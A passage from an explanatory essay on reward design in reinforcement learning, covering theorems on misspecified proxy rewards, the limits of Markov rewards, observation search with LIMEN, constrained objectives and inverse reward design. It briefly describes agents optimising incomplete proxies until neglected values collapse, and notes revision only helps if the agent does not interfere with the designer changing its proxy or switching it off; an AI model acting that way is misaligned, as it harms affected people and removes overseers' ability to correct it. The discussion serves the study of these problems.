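Marklund and colleagues partly address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes form groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. The same formula applies, with $p$ now the probability of reaching a group. They argue that the required information could still be enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But the groups are still independent of one another. If a few broad rules captured most of what the designer wanted, the agent could probably reach a safe group in almost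 any environment, and the bound would be small. So whether the result applies to real systems depends largely on how simple human preferences are at the level that matters for safety.

The agent must also be extremely capable. A third theorem shows that limiting it can help. In this version, the agent maximises the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies. Under a mild condition, any positive amount of information is enough for some proxy and penalty size to do better than $V_0$. Designers already use similar limits when they stop training early or keep a language model close to its original version. The theorem proves only that a suitable proxy and penalty size exist, so the designer still has to find them.

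### Does revising the reward avoid the problem?

Marklund and colleagues prove their theorems only for a reward fixed in advance. They expect that updating the reward would help, because the designer could see what the agent does and wouldn't have to anticipate everything. They leave open when updating would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Revising the reward violates the theorem's assumption that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what follows from the designer's preferences. A designer who has watched policies in the environment can concentrate on the outcomes that occur there. But if the designer develops the reward in a simulator, freezes it and gives it to a capable agent in the real world, the reward is again fixed before the agent learns what the new environment allows.

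*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more positive result about revision. In its model, the designer cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the proxy. Resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually means reducing another. The paper proves that, without revision, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the designer's utility below any given level under certain conditions, including that a neglected attribute can fall far enough.

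One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no value can fall below zero, and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | True value |
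|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 each | 6.4 each | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Halfway | 5.0 each | 5.0 each | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the true value rises and then falls. At first, the proxy contains the right attributes, because revenue and engagement are low and a little more of each is worth what is given up to get it. By the halfway point, increasing them further means giving up too much. A designer who checks then can stop the system or change the proxy.

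Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, this kind of revision guarantees improvement as long as some attributes are worth more than others for the resources they use. At each check, the designer must include the most valuable attributes in the proxy. The agent must not waste resources, since it could otherwise destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. It must also change the world slowly relative to how often the designer checks, and must not interfere with the designer's ability to change the proxy or switch the agent off. If the agent can also keep every attribute outside the proxy constant, repeated revision leads to the best possible state.

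In a simulator, the designer can easily meet the condition about speed, because a disastrous policy does no lasting harm and the next round starts afresh. Making sure that someone notices the neglected attributes is harder. Eureka revises its reward every round but never its fitness. The final reward reflects the designer's wishes only through the task description, the fitness and the language model's training, so extra rounds add information about the environment and the learner but not about what the designer wants. If the fitness doesn't measure how hard the robot presses, a hundred more rounds won't correct that unless a person looks at the forces and changes the fitness, the instruction or the reward.

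## What can the loop do when no Markov reward expresses the task?

A designer may know exactly what they want, measure it perfectly and still be unable to write it as a Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that such tasks exist and gives an algorithm for recognising them. For many such tasks, a reward design loop can still produce a policy the designer is happy with, but the reward used to train it may stop working when the environment changes.

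### Three ways to define a task

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent, Bob, only through a reward. Alice can define the task in three ways:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Any policy in the set will do, and no other policy will.
- **An ordering of policies.** Alice might consider some policies excellent, some tolerable and some terrible, and have no opinion about the rest.
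- **An ordering of trajectories.** For example, Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under 30 steps, or failing that to reach a halfway point in under 20.

A reward expresses the task if the returns from the starting state match Alice's definition. If she defines the task as a set of acceptable policies, the strict version requires them all to tie for the highest return. A looser version lets their returns differ, as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

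For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues prove that there are examples no Markov reward can express. One is "always move in the same direction" in a gridworld where the state is the agent's position. The four acceptable policies are one for each direction, but no Markov reward ranks all four above every policy that mixes directions, because the reward for moving left in one cell can't depend on which way the policy moves in the other cells.

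### A proof with two states

The smallest example has a left state and a right state, with actions 1 and 2 in each. The agent alternates between the states whichever action it takes. The policy (1,2) takes action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right. The designer wants the agent to take a different action in each state, so (1,2) and (2,1) are acceptable and (1,1) and (2,2) are not.

Let $r_L(i)$ be the reward for action $i$ on the left and $r_R(j)$ the reward for action $j$ on the right. Since the actions don't affect where the agent goes, every policy visits the two states at the same times. The return is therefore

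$$V(i,j) = d_L\, r_L(i) + d_R\, r_R(j)$$

where $d_L$ and $d_R$ are the discounted numbers of visits to each state. Adding the returns of the two acceptable policies gives

$$V(1,2) + V(2,1) = d_L\left[r_L(1) + r_L(2)\right] + d_R\left[r_R(1) + r_R(2)\right]$$

The two unacceptable policies also use each action once in each state, so their returns have the same sum:

$$V(1,2) + V(2,1) = V(1,1) + V(2,2)$$

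If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. So no Markov reward expresses this task, even in the looser sense. If the designer makes (1,2) and (2,1) tie for best, the other two policies must tie with them.

The looser requirement does help with some tasks. Suppose every policy except (2,2) is acceptable. A reward of 1 for action 1 in either state ranks the three acceptable policies above (2,2), although (1,1) earns twice as much as the other two. The same equation shows that if all three tied for best, (2,2) would tie with them.

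### One good policy, until something breaks

The designer may not need a reward that ranks all four policies correctly. If the fitness is 1 for an acceptable policy and 0 for any other, one acceptable policy is enough to reach the maximum fitness. A reward of 1 for action 1 on the left and 1 for action 2 on the right makes one such policy optimal. The table ignores discounting.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Reward per round trip | Possible if action 1 fails on the left? |
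|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | Yes | 2 | No |
| (1,1) | No | 1 | No |
| (2,2) | No | 1 | Yes |
| (2,1) | Yes | 0 | Yes |

Training on this reward produces the policy (1,2), and the loop has nothing left to improve. The reward ranks the other acceptable policy last, but this doesn't affect the fitness, which scores only the trained policy.

Suppose action 1 stops working on the left. An agent that trains again on the same reward learns (2,2), which is unacceptable, although (2,1) was available. If the designer measures the fitness again, they will see the failure and can fix it by rewarding action 1 on the right instead. Nobody makes that correction if the designer has already frozen the reward and handed it over.

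Rewarding action 2 on the left and action 1 on the right would have worked despite this failure, because it leads to (2,1) both before and after. But that reward gives the wrong result if action 2 fails on the left, because the task then requires action 2 on the right. The first failure requires $r_R(1) > r_R(2)$ and the second requires the opposite, so no Markov reward works for both.

Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments with the same states and actions, but no single reward that works in all of them. So a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will end up in may be unable to write the reward in advance, even though they could write one for any environment they were shown.

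### How can a designer tell whether a reward exists?

The algorithm relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes a particular action in a particular state. For a known environment, these weights are fixed numbers, so the requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Solving a linear program then finds the rewards that give the acceptable policies the largest margin over the others. If the largest margin is zero, no suitable reward exists.

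The algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with unacceptable ones that differ from an acceptable policy in exactly one state. With 50 states and four actions, there are at most 150 of these for each acceptable policy. Comparing every pair of policies would be infeasible, since there are about $10^{30}$ deterministic policies.

It is enough to check that every acceptable policy beats the 150 or so neighbours, which are the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Any policy can be turned into the best one by changing its action in one state at a time without ever lowering the return. If the starting policy is unacceptable, this path must pass through one of the neighbours before it enters the acceptable set. Acceptable policies that beat all the neighbours therefore also beat every unacceptable policy further away.

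Abel and colleagues' algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the number of acceptable policies. This is consistent with Banihashem and colleagues' NP-hardness result, because they studied the smallest change to an existing reward, with a set of acceptable policies that could be far too large to list. Abel and colleagues' problem becomes NP-hard too if the reward may take only a limited set of values, such as 0 and 1. The algorithm also needs a finite environment with known transition probabilities, so a designer couldn't run it directly on a Meta-World task, where the states are continuous.

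To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose their goals at random, so these results don't show how often a real designer would run into the problem.

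### Which goals actually need more than a Markov reward?

A designer can always write a Markov reward that makes a chosen deterministic policy optimal, provided the policy depends only on the current state. They can do this by giving a reward of 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for every other action. Any policy that acts differently in a state it reaches earns less reward. Policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches earn the same reward, but they also behave identically.

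This matters for the optimal reward problem, which requires only a reward whose trained policy has high fitness. If a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state has the highest possible fitness, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal, even if no Markov reward expresses the whole task. The designer usually doesn't know that policy in advance, so the loop still has to find a reward that leads to it.

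Editing the reward can't make a learner prefer a particular random policy over every fixed choice. Suppose a security robot should check the north door on 75% of its rounds and the south door on 25%, so that intruders can't predict it. Its expected return is a weighted average of the returns from the two choices, which can't exceed the higher of the two. The random policy can therefore at best tie with always choosing north and always choosing south, so the reward doesn't push the learner towards 75%.

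An entropy bonus can break the tie. With temperature $\tau$, the ratio between the two doors' probabilities is $\exp(\Delta/\tau)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their values. For a ratio of 3 to 1 at $\tau = 0.1$, the north door has to be worth about 0.11 more. But the result now also depends on the learner's settings. Halving the temperature makes the robot go north 90% of the time under the same reward.

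Other goals require the policy to remember something. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. Suppose the designer wants a high average total but dislikes variation, and scores a policy by its average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. If the state at the second step doesn't include the first number, a policy that depends only on the current state can't follow this strategy, so editing the reward won't produce it.

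### When is a Markov reward enough?

Bowling and colleagues' five axioms show where these goals go wrong. The axioms concern the designer's preferences between histories, including gambles in which chance decides which history occurs. Four of them come from the standard theory of rational choice:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent |
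| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B |

If preferences satisfy these four, a utility function $u$ gives every history a number, and the designer prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A reward then follows immediately. For a step $t$ after a history $h$, it is the change in utility:

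$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But computing them may require a record of everything that has happened, so they are not generally Markov.

The fifth axiom removes this dependence on history. Together with the other four, it holds exactly when the utility of a step $t$ followed by a history $h$ has the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

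with $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. An earlier step can shrink the difference between two continuations, or remove it, but can't reverse which is better. The two-state task breaks this rule. After action 1 on the left, the designer prefers action 2 on the right, and after action 2 they prefer action 1. Whichever they would prefer with no earlier step, one of these two beginnings has to reverse it or create a preference where there was none.

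A limit on average harm breaks the independence axiom instead. Suppose a delivery robot may collide with something on at most 1% of its trips. A fast route is worth 10 but has a 2% collision rate, and a slow route is worth 4 with a 1% rate. The designer prefers the slow route because the fast one exceeds the limit. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to stay in the depot, which is worth nothing and causes no collisions. The fast option is then worth 5 with a 1% collision rate, and the slow one is worth 2 with a 0.5% rate. Both are within the limit, so the designer prefers the fast option. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example and show that such limits can also break continuity.

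Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, derive exact conditions for when a single Markov reward can express a goal. They cover three classes: goals with several objectives, goals that take account of risk, and "modal" goals, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does (for example, "always be able to get back to the charger"). They find that in each class, a single Markov reward can't express most goals, and they outline special algorithms for some of these.

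### Adding memory to the state

In the two-state task, the designer can fix this by adding the agent's last action to the state on the right. A reward of 1 for choosing a different action is then Markov. Both acceptable behaviours are optimal, and if either action fails on the left, the agent still learns the correct response to the other. The same kind of change solves the example with two payments, where the state needs to record only whether the agent received 0 or 1.

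*Rewarding Behaviors* automates this kind of repair. Its algorithm takes a formal description of a reward that depends on history and constructs an equivalent Markov decision process, which ordinary methods can solve.

Adding memory to the state makes the problem larger. Remembering one action in the two-state task adds a single state, but remembering the last ten actions, with four to choose from, can multiply the number of states by about a million. The designer therefore wants to store only what matters for the task, such as a count of button presses, and must know what that is. The deployed agent must also be able to keep the same record.

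A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, can give a policy memory without anyone listing what to store. But this doesn't change the reward. In the two-state task, a policy that remembers its last action can earn no more reward than one that doesn't if the reward for each action on the right stays the same.

### Searching for observations as well as rewards

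Most reward design loops leave the policy's observations fixed. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) presents LIMEN, which revises both the observations and the reward. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes one Python function that turns the simulator's state into the policy's observations and another that computes the reward. LIMEN trains PPO policies on each pair of functions and scores the pair by the policies' success rate. It keeps an archive of varied designs, sorted by the number of observations and the complexity of the reward code, and tries 30 designs in each search.

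Jaswal and colleagues tested LIMEN on three gridworld puzzles and two robot tasks. In one robot task, a four-legged robot had to stay upright and near its starting point while the simulator pushed it. In the other, an arm had to follow a moving target. They retrained the best design for each task ten times. Success averaged 99% on both the easy and medium puzzles, 85% on the hard puzzle, 48% for the four-legged robot and 45% for the arm.

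Revising only the reward gave 19% on the medium puzzle and 1% on the hard one, as one would expect if the policy couldn't easily work out what it needed from its observations. Revising only the observations gave 0% on the arm task, where the policy already had the information but the reward for success was too sparse. Revising both wasn't always best, since revising only the reward reached 70% on the arm task. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that LIMEN's 94-number observations for that task were too complicated.

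The result for the hard puzzle depends heavily on luck. In two of five separate searches, the best designs reached 76% and 69%, while in the other three they stayed below 10%. The main result comes from the search that reached 76%.

The puzzle experiments also don't separate the benefit of giving the policy extra information from the benefit of better arranging the information it already receives. By default, the policy receives a 7 × 7 patch of the grid around the agent. LIMEN's code can read the entire grid, so it can give the policy the location of an object outside that patch. On a real robot, this extra information may not be available.

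LIMEN doesn't test what memory contributes, because its puzzle policies had a recurrent network in every condition and its robot policies never had one. Its observation code also uses only the simulator's current state, so the code can pass on history that the simulator already stores, such as the robot's previous action, but can't record additional history.

The robot tasks show that a loop can make progress on a goal that depends on history. The arm succeeds only if its average error over 500 steps is below 2 cm, and no reward based on the current error alone is equivalent to that test. LIMEN's best reward for the arm consists mainly of a term for being close to the target at each moment, with small terms for matching the target's movement and avoiding abrupt commands. Training on this substitute for the real test led to success about half the time.

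Feedback between rounds also helped more here than in most of BIRD's Meta-World tests. On the medium and hard puzzles, 30 designs that the language model wrote independently had average success rates of 2.1% and 0.8%. Even the best of them did far worse than the designs LIMEN found with the same number of attempts, which scored 97% and 76% during the search. Perhaps a design is less likely to work on the first attempt when both the observations and the reward have to be right.

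### Constraints and changing rewards

The designer can also keep several rewards separate instead of adding them up. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of Markov rewards can pick out that set. In the two-state task, one reward could count uses of action 1 and another uses of action 2. If the designer requires at least one of each per round trip, only the policies (1,2) and (2,1) pass.

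But a policy that tosses a coin in each state also passes, because on average it uses each action once per round trip. On half of those trips it uses the same action twice, so limits on averages are a poor fit for a rule that should hold every time. The guarantee covers deterministic policies, whereas learners such as PPO normally train stochastic ones.

They suit the delivery robot better, since its limit really is an average. A fixed penalty can't reliably enforce that limit. Let the penalty for a collision be $\lambda$:

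| Option | Worth after the penalty |
|---|---|
| Fast route | $10 - 0.02\lambda$ |
| Slow route | $4 - 0.01\lambda$ |
| Stay in the depot | $0$ |

If $\lambda$ is below 500, the robot always takes the fast route and breaks the limit. If it is above 500, the robot never leaves the depot. At exactly 500 these two options tie, and the slow route is worse than both. The best policy within the limit is to take the fast route on half the trips, but no penalty makes the robot prefer it.

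Changing the penalty during training avoids this problem. The designer, or a program, raises $\lambda$ when the robot collides too often and lowers it when collisions are below the limit. The policy then swings between the fast route and the depot, and the mixture over the whole of training can settle near one half. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) generalises this into a game between two players, one choosing the policy and the other choosing the reward. The method covers limits on average cost and "pure exploration", where the agent should spread its visits across the environment. A fixed reward can't express these goals in general. In exploration, for example, a fixed reward that favours one room attracts the agent to that room, whereas a changing reward can favour whichever room the agent has neglected.

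This differs from ordinary reward revision, where each new reward should be better than the last and the designer keeps the final one. A robot trained on the final penalty alone might take the fast route on every trip. To reproduce the mixture, the designer has to save policies from different stages of training and pick one at random for each trip, or train a new policy to imitate the mixture. There is no finished reward for someone else to inspect or reuse. The robot can also exceed the collision limit while the penalty is still adjusting, which is harmless in a simulator but dangerous on a street.

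### What would inverse reward design infer?

If the true goal lies outside its prior, inverse reward design can become confident in the wrong reward.

Suppose the designer of the two-state task writes the earlier reward, which favours action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right. The program allows only four possible true rewards, each of which gives 1 for a favoured action in each state. With equal prior probabilities and $\beta = 3$, it computes a 95% probability that the designer favours action 2 on the right, regardless of what happens on the left. If action 1 then fails on the left, a robot that maximises its expected return chooses (2,2).

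The designer now writes a separate reward for the environment with the failed action, and this one favors action 1 on the right. The program now has one piece of evidence for each action, so its estimate goes back to 50%. The designer wanted the same thing both times, but the program treats the two rewards as contradictory mistakes.

The formula doesn't require Markov rewards. The features that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use describe a whole trajectory, so one of them could record whether the two actions differed. Suppose the program includes a fifth possibility, with the same prior probability as the others, in which different actions are worth 2 and matching actions are worth 0. Its probability is 33% after the designer's original reward and rises to 85% after the reward for the environment with the failed action, because it explains both rewards.

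Someone still has to think of the feature, and planning becomes harder. Under this reward, the robot must remember what it did on the left to choose its action on the right, so it needs extra memory or a planner that compares whole trajectories. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues met a similar difficulty with worst-case planning. Even if every reward in the posterior is Markov, the lowest total over a trajectory generally isn't a sum of separate rewards for each step, so standard methods for Markov decision processes no longer apply. They apply again if the planner takes the worst case separately at each step, because the total is then a sum of per-step rewards.
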